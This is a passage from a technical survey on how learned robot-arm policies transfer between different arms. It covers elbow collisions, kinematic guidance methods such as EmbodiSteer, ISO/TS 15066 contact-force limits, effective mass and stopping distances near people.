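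Changing the action coordinates does little by itself to help a skill transfer. In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026), two simulated two-armed robots each attempted tasks that had been demonstrated only on the other. A policy with joint commands succeeded in 24% of trials and one with end-effector displacements in 26%. Success reached 61.3% with a latent code trained to be similar whenever two gripper motions were similar, even across robots. The similarity measure compares the direction of the motions and largely ignores their size, so a slow reach and a fast reach along the same line count as nearly the same. This helps the skill transfer, but each robot's own decoder still determines the speed. The researchers leave aligning motions at different speeds to future work.

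Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Then-stEer*, work on the fine-tuning step itself. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs it, on chunks of actions from the pretraining robots. A second autoencoder does the same for the new robot, with a penalty on codes that would be rare among the old robots:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{new}}(z)\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}(z)\big).$$

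This form of the penalty pushes the new robot's actions into one region of the existing code space. During fine-tuning, the policy learns to turn random noise into an action chunk, and the method adds a correction

$$g \propto -\nabla_{\hat a}\,\big\lVert E(\hat a)-E(a)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat a$ is the unfinished action, $a$ the demonstrated one and $E$ the second autoencoder's encoder. The correction pulls the policy's output towards the demonstrated motion as the code represents it.

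Across 17 simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 31.8% to 41.6% for the policy RDT-1B and from 36.1% to 44.8% for π0. The researchers also fine-tuned π0 for a real two-armed RealMan robot with seven joints per arm, using 160 demonstrations for each of four kitchen tasks. Average success was 16.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 58.1% with the method, a difference of 41.4 points, although the abstract gives the gain as 32 points.

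The ordinary fine-tuned policy often moved abruptly and collided with things, and it pressed too hard on the lid of a steamer, even though all its new demonstrations came from the robot it was controlling. Training on data from the same robot was therefore not enough to make its motion gentle. The policy trained with the new method moved more smoothly and used less force on the lid. A policy that imitates its demonstrators more accurately will also imitate their gentleness, which is probably the main safety benefit of such methods.

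That benefit is limited to what the demonstrators did. The codes in *Align-Then-stEer* describe only actions, not what the cameras saw, so a slow approach to a cup and a slow approach to a hand look alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that staying within the old code space helps preserve what the policy learned in pretraining. That could include slowing down for people, but they did not test for it. They did have a person reach in during a task and take a bun from the gripper or move the ingredients. The new method recovered and finished in none of five trials on one task, two of five on another and three of five on a third. The results do not include the arm's speed while the person's hand was there.

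## Arm geometry and collisions away from the gripper

Even when the gripper follows the right path at the right speed, the rest of the arm can hit something. A person demonstrating a task can see the robot's elbow and will choose gripper paths that keep it below a shelf. A policy that outputs end-effector actions learns those gripper paths. On an arm with different proportions, the same paths may drive the elbow into the shelf.

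### From joint angles to the gripper and back

Forward kinematics calculates the gripper's pose from the joint angles $q$ and the link lengths, and it always gives exactly one answer. Inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles from the gripper's pose, and it may give one answer, several, infinitely many or none. A gripper pose sets six conditions, three for position and three for orientation. An arm with six joints can usually meet them in a finite number of ways, according to the counting rule in the University of Illinois' *Chapter 6. Inverse Kinematics*. An arm with seven has a spare joint, so if it can reach the pose, it can usually do so in infinitely many ways.

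According to the chapter, some solutions exceed a joint's limits or run the arm into itself or an obstacle, and the gripper's task doesn't determine which solution is best. The robot's software has to choose one, often depending on the joint angles from which it starts searching. In *Manipulator Differential Kinematics*, Haviland and Corke (2022) tested standard solvers on 10,000 reachable poses for a UR5 arm. The solvers failed on 5% to 11% of the poses with a single starting guess, but solved all of them when they could restart from new random guesses. A restart may reach the pose with the elbow in a different place, so a new solver can change the arm's clearance even if the policy and the robot stay the same.

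### Two arms under one shelf

Consider an arm that moves in a vertical plane, with an upper arm of length $L_1$ and a forearm of length $L_2$. The gripper has to reach a point at the height of the base, a distance $d$ away. The elbow then lies at a horizontal distance $x$ from the base and a height $h$ above it, where

$$x = \frac{d^2 + L_1^2 - L_2^2}{2d}, \qquad h = \sqrt{L_1^2 - x^2}.$$

A shelf runs above the workspace at a height of 0.30 meters, and the cup is 0.6 meters from the base.

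| | Short arm | Long arm |
|---|---|---|
| Upper arm and forearm | 0.4 m and 0.4 m | 0.6 m and 0.4 m |
| Horizontal distance from base to elbow | 0.30 m | 0.47 m |
| Height of elbow | 0.26 m | 0.38 m |
| Position relative to shelf | About 4 cm below | About 8 cm above |

The short arm reaches the cup, while the long arm hits the shelf on the way. Both arms have a second solution with the elbow pointing down, but on a robot bolted to a table, the elbow would hit the tabletop.

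The elbow rises as the gripper moves closer to the base. The short arm's elbow stays below the shelf when the gripper is at least 0.53 meters from the base. A careful demonstrator would learn to keep the gripper at least that far out, and a policy could pick up the habit from the recordings. On the long arm, the habit gives almost no protection, because the elbow is above shelf height whenever the gripper is between 0.26 and 0.78 meters from the base.

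Real arms differ by even more. The documentation of ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, gives link lengths of 0.425 and 0.392 meters for the UR5 and 0.612 and 0.572 meters for the larger UR10. When the wrist is level with the shoulder and 0.6 meters from it, the formula gives an elbow height of 0.28 meters above the shoulder for the UR5 and 0.51 meters for the UR10, ignoring the sideways offsets between links.

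The formula also treats links as lines with no thickness. The short arm's centerline clears the shelf by 3.5 centimeters, so a link with a radius of 4 centimeters would scrape it.

A policy that outputs joint angles fails more visibly than one that outputs end-effector actions. If the long arm copies the short arm's joint angles, its gripper ends up 15 centimeters too far out and 13 centimeters too high, and it misses the cup. With end-effector actions, the gripper goes to the right place and the error appears only at the elbow.

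### Spare joints and stretched arms

The Jacobian $J(q)$ is the matrix that converts joint speeds into gripper velocity, $\nu = J(q)\,\dot q$. For an arm with a spare joint, the second part of *Manipulator Differential Kinematics* gives the joint speeds as

$$\dot q = J^+\nu + (I - J^+J)\,\dot q_{\text{null}},$$

where $J^+$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that a non-square matrix lacks. The first term moves the gripper with the smallest joint speeds that will do the job. The second moves the joints without moving the gripper, and engineers can use it for other purposes, such as keeping the elbow away from a shelf. If they leave it at zero, obstacles play no part in the calculation.

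A spare joint would let the long arm reach the cup without hitting the shelf. Its elbow could swing a little over 37 degrees around the line from shoulder to wrist, which would bring it below the shelf. But this would also put the elbow 23 centimeters out to the side, where a colleague may be standing. The recorded gripper path is the same for both elbow positions.

Parts of an arm can also move much faster than its gripper near a singularity, a pose in which the gripper cannot move in some direction however the joints turn. A fully stretched arm is the simplest example. Suppose the gripper moves towards the base at 40 mm/s, the careful speed from the previous section. When the short arm is two centimeters short of full stretch, its elbow moves at 90 mm/s, and when it is one millimeter short, at about 400 mm/s. With its gripper at the same distance from the base, the long arm is still well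 short of full stretch, and its elbow moves at only 27 mm/s. A policy that has learned to move the gripper slowly can therefore still move other parts of the arm fast.

Singularities and limited reach can also cause the task itself to fail. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) describes a policy that expresses gripper actions in the camera's coordinates. It was generally more robust than π0 but occasionally failed when a pose was unreachable or near a singularity.

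Robot makers take the elbow into account. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists a speed limit that covers the elbow as well as the tool, because no point between the elbow and the tool can move faster than both of them. The company's *Configurable Safety Functions* describes safety planes, which mark off parts of the room and can apply to the tool alone or to the tool and the elbow. If an engineer selects the tool alone, the elbow can still cross the plane.

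### Joint readings from an unfamiliar arm

A policy that receives joint readings could in principle learn where the elbow is, but on a new arm the same readings describe a different shape. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026), a policy trained with a Panda arm completed a task with a bowl in 27 of 30 episodes on the Panda. When software translated the joint readings of new arms into the Panda's joint space, the policy completed 24 episodes on a KUKA IIWA, 22 on a Kinova Gen3 and 16 on a UR5e. When it received each arm's own joint angles instead, it completed 1 episode on the KUKA and none on the other two.

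The translation lets the skill work on the new arm, but it may make the arm worse at avoiding obstacles. The program now receives joint angles for a Panda instead of the arm it is controlling. If it had learned to use those readings to keep the elbow away from obstacles, it would be trying to clear them with the Panda's elbow rather than the real one.

### Collisions in EmbodiSteer

*EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of this problem. The researchers trained policies for three simulated tasks (placing toast, turning on a faucet and making coffee) on 200 demonstrations each, performed by a floating gripper with no arm attached and no obstacles around it. They then ran each policy, without further training, on nine arms with the same gripper and camera mounting.

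Without obstacles, the policies succeeded in 90.0% of runs, so the skill transferred well. With obstacles around the workspace, success fell to 35.7%, and the robot collided in 57.6% of runs. The faucet task shows how much the arm matters. Every row of this table uses the same policy and obstacle layouts. The table also includes results with the guidance method described below.

| Arm | Collisions, no guidance | Collisions, with guidance | Success, no guidance | Success, with guidance |
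|---|---|---|---|---|
| iiwa7 | 28% | 17% | 66% | 76% |
| Sawyer | 29% | 7% | 80% | 87% |
| Gen3, seven joints | 40% | 2% | 42% | 61% |
| Gen3, six joints | 41% | 7% | 73% | 90% |
| xArm7 | 61% | 28% | 41% | 52% |
| UR5 | 86% | 23% | 11% | 32% |
| Rizon4 | 88% | 88% | 12% | 15% |
| xArm6 | 89% | 30% | 26% | 75% |
| Panda | 94% | 42% | 23% | 57% |

Testing this policy only on the iiwa7 would not have shown an engineer how it would behave on the Panda. The arm mattered less in some tasks, though. Across arms, unguided collision rates ranged from 44% to 85% for coffee but only from 49% to 59% for toast. In some runs the gripper itself also hit obstacles, which can happen on any arm and may explain the narrow range for toast.

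Wang and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR5 and a real Panda. People used a handheld gripper to demonstrate three tasks, again without extra obstacles: moving blocks from a bowl to a cup, putting a bouquet in a vase, and moving a banana from a pen holder to a cup. Together, the robots succeeded in 49 of 60 trials without obstacles. With obstacles, they succeeded in 25 of 60 trials and had collisions in 58.

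These obstacles could tip over or slide, so a robot could knock one aside and continue. Only two trials had no collisions, so at least 23 of the 25 successful trials included a collision.

### How the guidance works

EmbodiSteer leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds information about the robot's body while the policy is producing its actions. It relies on the denoising steps of a diffusion policy, which are small corrections that gradually turn random numbers into a chunk of actions. Here each chunk contains 16 gripper poses and takes 16 denoising steps to produce.

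1. It creates a draft of 16 joint poses for the target arm, which at first are little more than noise around the arm's current pose.
2. Forward kinematics converts the draft into gripper poses, and the policy improves these by one denoising step.
3. The Jacobian converts the improvement into small changes of the joint angles. A damping term prevents large joint movements near singularities.
4. The software calculates the clearance of the whole arm at each of the 16 poses and adjusts the joints wherever the clearance is too small.

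It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the denoising is complete, then sends the joint poses to the robot. The condition in step 4 is

$$h(q_i) = \mathrm{SDF}\big(\mathcal{E}(q_i), \mathcal{O}\big) \ge d_{\text{safe}}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,16,$$

where $\mathcal{E}(q_i)$ is the space that this particular robot occupies in pose $q_i$ and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of obstacles. SDF stands for signed distance function, which gives the gap between the two, or a negative number if they overlap. The software represents the robot as a set of spheres attached to its links. The margin $d_{\text{safe}}$ was between 5 and 10 centimeters, depending on the obstacle layout.

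If a pose breaks the condition, the software looks for the cheapest joint change $\Delta q$ that restores the missing clearance:

$$\min_{\Delta q}\; \tfrac12\,\Delta q^\top\big(J^\top W J + \lambda I\big)\Delta q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top \Delta q \ge \gamma\,(d_{\text{safe}} - h).$$

The term with $J$ penalizes any change that moves the gripper, and the weights in $W$ set how strongly it penalizes shifting and turning. The small constant $\lambda$ adds a slight penalty on all joint movement. The solution therefore moves the elbow and keeps the gripper where the policy placed it, as far as the arm allows. The strength $\gamma$ starts near zero, because early drafts are mostly noise, and approaches one in the later steps. Each correction is limited to 0.1 radians per joint, which is enough to move an elbow 0.4 meters from the shoulder by about 4 centimeters.

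In simulation, guidance cut collisions from 57.6% to 11.5% of runs and raised success from 35.7% to 64.2%. Two further rounds with new random seeds changed these averages by at most about one percentage point. On the real robots, collisions fell from 58 to 4 in 60 trials, and successes rose to 47, close to the 49 without obstacles. A guided chunk took about 0.1 seconds to compute, roughly twice as long as one from the policy alone.

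Two simpler alternatives also reduced collisions. Generating 16 candidate chunks and choosing the one with the most clearance lowered them only to 54.8%. Letting the policy finish, solving the inverse kinematics and then making a single correction using the arm's geometry lowered them to 17.9%. Most of the reduction therefore comes from giving the software the shape of the arm and the obstacles, and correcting the draft at every step adds a smaller gain. Another variant, which pushed the arm away from obstacles without protecting the gripper's path, left collisions at 33.5% and lowered success to 30.1%, below the unguided policy's rate.

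The results don't show a clear advantage from a spare joint, although one should make all this easier. Two of the arms came in six-joint and seven-joint versions. With guidance, the seven-joint versions had nearly the same collision rates over the three tasks as the six-joint versions but succeeded less often (61% against 73% for the xArm, and 64% against 71% for the Gen3). They also did worse on the faucet task without any obstacles, so the guidance probably didn't cause their lower success rates.

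### No avoidance habit to lose

The collisions in these experiments show that a policy trained only on gripper motion has no information about the arm behind the gripper. They do not show a policy losing its caution, because the demonstrations contained no obstacles and the policies had never learned to avoid any. Both the obstacles and the arms were new to them.

An extra experiment partly separates the two explanations. Wang and colleagues trained another faucet policy on floating-gripper demonstrations that included obstacles. Success rose by 2.4 percentage points but remained 16.6 points below the guided version. Seeing obstacles in training was evidently not enough, which makes sense because a floating gripper has no elbow to keep clear of them. They report no collision rate for this policy, so it may have learned to keep the gripper away from obstacles but still hit them with the arm.

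To measure lost caution, researchers would have to train a policy on a complete arm whose demonstrators kept the elbow clear, check that the policy does so too, and then compare its clearance on a second arm. (*CrossSafe*, a later subject, is closer to that question.)

### Limits of geometric guidance

EmbodiSteer requires obstacle locations. In all the main tests, including those on real robots, it received the position and size of each obstacle as a box. When the researchers added random errors to these boxes, with a standard deviation of one centimeter, and three degrees for rotation, collisions in the coffee task rose from 2.8% to 6.8% and success fell from 57.2% to 44.6%. A colleague's forearm is harder to avoid than these obstacles because it moves and nobody supplies its dimensions.

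The method also does not guarantee clearance. It assumes that distance changes linearly with joint angles near the current pose, which holds only for small movements, and the cap can cut a correction short. It also reacts only once the arm is inside the margin, so it cannot plan a different route in advance. In the faucet task, it made no difference to collisions on the Rizon4.

Corrections can disrupt the task and make the motion less smooth. A small shift of the gripper just before a grasp can make the robot miss or drop the object, and a large one can move the arm into situations the demonstrations never covered. In a comparison of guided and unguided drafts, typical joint steps hardly changed in five of six settings, but the sharpest change of motion on the UR5 in the coffee task was 4.6 times as large with guidance. A person nearby might find such a jerk alarming even if the arm stays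 clear of them.

*See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026) splits the work in a similar way for robot hands. The trained hand policy stays fixed, and a separate solver moves the arm, accounting for joint limits and each link's distance from the obstacles. In simulation, the hand still grasped its object with three obstacles in the way.

### Link thickness in whole-arm contact

Sometimes the arm is supposed to touch things. *Beyond the End-Effector* (Huang, Seita and Bıyık, 2026) describes a robot that pushes or lifts objects with its forearm or wrist while its gripper is busy, as a person with full hands might close a door with an elbow. The method, Whole-Arm Contact Learning (WACL), learns from ten bare-hand demonstrations per task where to press on the object and from which direction. An optimizer then uses a model of the robot to choose the link, the point on that link and the joint angles.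 Huang, Seita and Bıyık changed only the robot model to move from an xArm 7 to a Franka FR3.

| Task for the arm | Requirement for the gripper | xArm 7 | FR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a coffee machine's handle | Hold a cup upright | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| Close a cabinet | Hold a plate level | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Turn off a faucet | Stay above the sink | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Press a button | Stay within reach of a short rope | 9/10 | 8/10 |

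Three of the four tasks transferred almost unchanged. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in success on the coffee machine mainly to the FR3's thicker, rounder links, which settle less easily on the slim handle and sweep through more space around it. That is plausible, but a difference of three successes in ten trials could also be due to chance, and they tested only two arms.

Unlike the unguided policies in *EmbodiSteer*, WACL had an exact model of the new arm's shape. The optimizer can use this model to reject motions that would hit something, but the arm's links may still be too thick for any motion to be acceptable. If the optimizer finds no acceptable motion, it returns no plan and the robot stays still, which the researchers count as a failure. The gripper requirements protect the cup, the plate and the rest of the gripper's task, but Huang and colleagues state that these requirements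 don't guarantee the safety of people near the robot.

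## Mass, payload and stopping distance near people

How badly a robot arm hurts a person it hits depends partly on the arm's mass and how much it has slowed before contact. A careful demonstrator judges by eye how slowly to move so that a bump would be harmless, and how early to brake so that the arm stops in time. A policy can move a heavier robot at exactly the same speeds, start braking at the same distance from people, and still hurt someone, because the heavier arm hits harder at the same speed and often takes longer to stop.

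### The contact model

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force that a robot may exert on each part of the body. It converts these force limits into speed limits by modeling a collision as two masses connected by a spring. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) sets out the derivation.

A robot of effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ towards a body part of mass $m_H$, which is at rest. The spring between them, with stiffness $k$, represents soft tissue. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and at that moment the robot and the body part move at a common speed $v_*$. Conservation of momentum gives

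$$m_R\,v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*.$$

The kinetic energy that has disappeared from the motion by then is

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12\,\mu v^2, \qquad \frac1\mu = \frac1{m_R} + \frac1{m_H},$$

where $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. The model assumes that all this energy goes into the tissue, and a spring compressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal gives

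$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit for the body part. For the robot, the specification uses the estimate

$$m_R = \frac M2 + m_L,$$

where $M$ is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload, including any gripper or tool. If the person is moving too, $v$ is the speed at which the two approach each other.

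The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which pain began at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the sustained force, except on the head. The limit for the back of the hand is 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 newtons for brief contact.

### A hand against a table

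Suppose a gripper comes down on a hand resting on a table. The hand cannot recoil, so $m_H$ is effectively infinite and $\mu$ equals $m_R$. The specification gives the hand a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter. The data table compares two arms, whose moving masses roughly match those of a KUKA iiwa and a UR10e.

| | Light arm | Heavy arm | Heavy arm with 10 kg payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving mass $M$ | 20 kg | 30 kg | 30 kg |
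| Effective mass $m_R$ | 10 kg | 15 kg | 25 kg |
| Force at 0.30 m/s | 260 N | 318 N | 411 N |
| Highest speed within 280 N | 0.32 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

A demonstrator who slows the light arm to 0.30 meters per second near a colleague's hand stays within the force limit. If the engineers scale the actions correctly, a policy that learned this habit will give the same output for the heavy arm, loaded or not, and move it at 0.30 meters per second. The predicted force is then 38 newtons over the limit when the heavy arm is empty and 131 newtons over when it carries 10 kilograms.

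The robot's mass matters much less if the hand is free to move. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms, which is so small that it largely determines $\mu$. At 0.30 meters per second, the predicted force is about 62 newtons for the light arm and 63 for the heavy arm with its payload. A policy that moves at the same speed over a table as in open space may therefore be gentle in open space but painful over the table, and the difference grows with the arm's mass.

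In the earlier example of action scaling, Robot B approached a person at 200 millimeters per second. At that speed, the model gives a force on a trapped hand of 173 newtons with the light arm, 212 with the heavy arm and 274 with the payload. All three forces are acceptable for a brief contact but exceed the sustained limit.

Engineers disagree about which limit applies to a trapped hand if the robot backs away immediately. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification defines sustained contact by both whether the person is trapped and how long the force lasts. It is therefore unclear whether a short blow to a trapped hand counts as sustained contact. Using the 140-newton limit instead of the 280-newton limit halves every permitted speed in the table.

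Other body parts have very different limits. For a Franka Panda without a gripper or payload, Zanella and colleagues calculated average permitted speeds of 2.2 meters per second for a hand and 0.22 for the face, assuming that the person could recoil. A robot that cannot tell which part it might hit has to keep to the lower speed everywhere. The specification also limits pressure, so halving the contact area halves the permitted speed. A narrower tool can therefore make an approach unsafe even if it weighs no more than the old one.

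### The limits in the 2025 standard

ISO 10218-2:2025 includes most of ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of the new standard. The contents list in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the identical British edition, labels Annex M "informative", meaning it offers guidance. Annex L, on the distance a robot must keep from people, is "normative", meaning it contains requirements.

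The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can count as collaborative. An application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. An arm that met the limits with one gripper, payload and policy might therefore not meet them if any of these changes.

The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not set limits for a robot that helps in a kitchen with children around. The pain study doesn't fill that gap because its volunteers were healthy adults. The limits may also change. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a project on biomechanical thresholds, begun in June 2025, as the successor to the 2016 specification.

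### Effective mass and pose

Half the moving mass is a rough estimate, because an arm feels heavier in some poses and directions than in others. A more exact formula is

$$m_u(q) = \frac{1}{u^\top J(q)\,B(q)^{-1}J(q)^\top u},$$

where $u$ is the direction of impact and $J(q)$ is the Jacobian for the point of contact. The inertia matrix $B(q)$ describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration in pose $q$.

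For example, suppose an arm has one joint and a uniform link that weighs 12 kilograms and is 0.8 meters long. Its rotational inertia about the joint is 2.56 kg·m². For a sideways blow at distance $r$ from the joint, the formula for effective mass reduces to the inertia divided by $r^2$. The effective mass at the tip is 4 kilograms, whereas the specification's estimate would be 6. A payload at the tip adds its full mass to the effective mass.

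Halfway along the link, the effective mass is 16 kilograms, four times that at the tip, but this point moves only half as fast. A trapped hand therefore receives the same force at either place, and a slow-moving elbow may be as dangerous as the faster gripper.

A push straight along the link cannot turn the joint, so the formula gives an infinite mass. Real arms flex a little, but an arm that is almost fully stretched can still feel very heavy along its length. The specification advises against contact in such poses.

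Motors and gears add effective mass that the robot's weight does not reveal. In *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics*, Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026) give the total inertia at a joint as

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_L + i^2 J_M,$$

where $J_L$ is the inertia on the arm's side of the gearbox, $J_M$ the motor's inertia and $i$ the gear ratio. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.00002 kg·m² adds 0.2 kg·m² through a 100:1 gearbox and almost 1 kg·m² through their 222:1 gearbox. Half a meter from the joint, those amounts feel like an extra 0.8 and 3.9 kilograms. Two arms that weigh the same on a scale can therefore hit with different force.

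### Forces measured on real arms

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the contact model by driving two robot arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa, down onto a force gauge. The gauge had the stiffness that the specification gives for a hand, was padded to imitate the back of one, and was fixed firmly to the table so that it could not recoil. They recorded 934 impacts, more than 400 with each arm, at speeds from 0.20 to 0.40 meters per second and at various distances and heights.

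At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100% within one arm's workspace and was highest low down and close to the base. Svarny and colleagues fitted an equation to the UR10e's results. At 0.30 meters per second, it gives about 454 newtons at a point 0.61 meters out from the base and 0.14 meters up, and about 210 newtons at 0.89 meters out and 0.46 meters up. The specification's formula gives 318 newtons for both. A robot using an approach speed learned at the far side of the table could therefore hurt someone near its base.

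The formula does better at comparing the two arms. At a point 0.70 meters out and 0.14 meters up, the fitted equations give 303 newtons for the KUKA and 387 for the UR10e, a ratio of 1.28. The formula predicts 260 and 318, a ratio of 1.22. It correctly predicts that the UR10e hits harder, and by roughly how much, but both of its forces are too low.

The UR10e bounced back after the impact because its controller withdrew it, while the KUKA stayed in contact and vibrated. If a robot that bounces back only has to meet the limit for brief contact, this can reverse the order of the permitted speeds, letting the heavier UR10e move faster than the KUKA. At a point 0.8 meters out and 0.4 meters up, Svarny and colleagues found that the UR10e could move at 0.36 meters per second within the 280-newton limit for brief contact, while the KUKA could move at only 0.20 meters per second within the 140-newton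 limit for sustained contact.

Kirschner and colleagues tested four robot arms at speeds slightly below the formula's limit for a trapped hand, so every force should have stayed under 280 newtons.

| Robot | Estimated effective mass | Speed | Force nearer the base | Force farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 5.54 kg | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 6.75 kg | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
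| UR10e | 10.87 kg | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Techman TM5 | 11.35 kg | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Nearer the base, all four robots exceeded the limit, the TM5 by 147 newtons. (Kirschner and colleagues write that the UR10e was also more than 100 newtons over, but the figure in their table is 36.) The TM5's result is especially surprising because they didn't have the mass of its moving parts and used its total mass instead, which should have made the prediction too high. For a person's back, however, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 newtons.

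Treating the trapped hand as free would have been much worse, because the formula then permits about 1.25 meters per second. Kirschner and colleagues expected forces above the gauge's limit of 500 newtons at that speed, so they skipped the test.

Even for a single robot model, the effective mass is uncertain. For the UR10e, Svarny and colleagues used 15 kilograms, and Kirschner and colleagues used 10.87. For a trapped hand, the maximum permitted speed is 0.26 meters per second with the first figure and 0.31 with the second.

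A more exact estimate of a robot's effective mass doesn't necessarily give a safer speed. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating the mass for each pose, which they say improves both performance and safety. Kirschner and colleagues tried this on the Franka arm, the only one for which they had a full dynamic model. The calculated mass fell from 5.54 to 2.9 kilograms, and they raised the test speed from 0.40 to 0.55 meters per second. The force measured nearer the base then reached 413 newtons. For a trapped hand, this measurement deserves more weight than Zanella and colleagues' recommendation, which rests on calculations.

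The contact model probably fails here because it leaves out the controller. It describes a mass that coasts into the tissue, but a real arm's motors may keep driving until the robot detects the collision. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, found evidence for this in 2,250 further impacts on three robots. They estimated the mass that would have produced the measured force and duration of each impact. For the UR10e at low speeds, this mass was as high as 60 kilograms, about five times the calculated effective mass.

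The way a robot stops after contact also changes the force. Svarny and colleagues covered the UR10e with a soft skin that triggers a stop when pressed. Compared with the bare arm, the peak force on a fixed gauge fell by an average of 10% with the gentler of two stop settings and by 56% with the emergency stop. With the emergency stop, however, the arm no longer bounced back and kept pressing on the gauge with less than 140 newtons. Copying a policy to a second UR10e without its stop settings could therefore more than double the peak force of a collision.

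Despite these measurements, the formula is still useful for explaining why mass, payload and trapping matter, and it ranked Svarny and colleagues' two arms correctly. But an engineer cannot rely on it to certify that a learned speed is safe on a new robot. Svarny and colleagues don't expect even their own fitted equations to hold for other robots, or for other directions and points of contact on the same arm.

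### The distance needed to stop

A robot can also avoid contact by stopping before it reaches the person, which is the aim of the speed and separation monitoring mentioned earlier. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake |
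| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking |
| $C$ | Distance a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty about the person's position |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty about the robot's position |

If the person's speed isn't measured, the specification sets it at 1.6 meters per second, a brisk walk. For example, a robot might move at 0.5 meters per second, react in 0.1 seconds and brake steadily for 0.4 seconds. In those 0.5 seconds the person covers 0.80 meters, while the robot covers 0.05 meters before braking and 0.10 meters during it. Adding 0.20 meters for $C$ and the two uncertainties brings the required separation to 1.15 meters.

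A heavier robot that takes 0.8 seconds to brake needs 1.89 meters, which is 0.74 meters more. The robot's own motion accounts for only 0.10 meters of the increase. The rest is the distance the person walks while the robot is still braking. A demonstrator who watches only the gripper would probably underestimate how much earlier the heavier robot has to react.

If the person stands still, a simpler bound is available. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, write it as

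$$v \le \frac{d}{T_s},$$

where $d$ is the gap and $T_s$ the stopping time. With a gap of 0.3 meters, a robot that stops in 0.4 seconds may move at 0.75 meters per second, and one that stops in 0.8 seconds at 0.375. The bound leaves some room, because a robot that brakes steadily covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed.

This stopping margin can disappear when a policy moves to another arm. Suppose the policy has learned to approach at 0.75 meters per second and to start braking when a hand is 0.3 meters away. With steady braking, the faster-stopping arm comes to rest 15 centimeters from the hand, while the slower-stopping arm comes to rest just as it touches the hand. If braking starts 0.1 seconds late, the first arm still stops 7.5 centimeters short, but the second hits the hand at 0.375 meters per second. If the second arm is the 30-kilogram one and the hand is against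 a table, the contact formula predicts a force of about 400 newtons.

Lucci and colleagues combine the two kinds of protection. Their rule for a trapped body part is

$$v \le \frac{d}{T_s} + \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,m_R}},$$

which lets a robot approach faster as long as it can slow down to a safe contact speed by the time it arrives. At 0.3 meters from a trapped hand, the light arm with a stopping time of 0.4 seconds could move at 1.07 meters per second, and the heavy arm with 0.8 seconds at 0.64. When Lucci and colleagues tested the rule on ABB's small two-armed YuMi, they had to reduce the force limits to a tenth of their normal values. The YuMi already met the normal limits at full speed, so the rule would never have slowed it down. On that robot, a policy that had never learned to slow down near people could still keep within the contact limits, at least with the equipment they used.

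### Stopping times from robot makers

A loaded arm takes longer to stop because the brakes have more mass to slow. For one joint turning at speed $\omega$, with rotational inertia $I$, the stopping time is roughly

$$T_s = \frac{I\,\omega}{\tau_b - \tau_g},$$

where $\tau_b$ is the braking torque and $\tau_g$ the torque from gravity in the direction of motion. Take the 12-kilogram link again, with its tip moving at 1 meter per second and a braking torque of 100 newton-meters. In a horizontal swing, gravity plays no part, and a 5-kilogram payload lengthens the stop from 0.03 to 0.07 seconds.

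When the link is level and moving downwards, gravity works against the brakes. Without a payload, gravity offsets 47 of the brakes' 100 newton-meters of torque, and the link stops in 0.06 seconds. With the payload, it offsets 86, and stopping takes about 0.53 seconds. The tip travels 26 centimeters before stopping instead of 3. A policy that learned when to brake with an empty gripper could brake far too late with a full one.

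Manufacturers therefore publish stopping data for several loads. Universal Robots' *UR10e User Manual* (2021) has separate charts for the base and shoulder joints at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum payload, with the shoulder moving downward. The elbow has one chart for all payloads. Epson's *Appendix B* also varies speed and arm extension in the same three steps.

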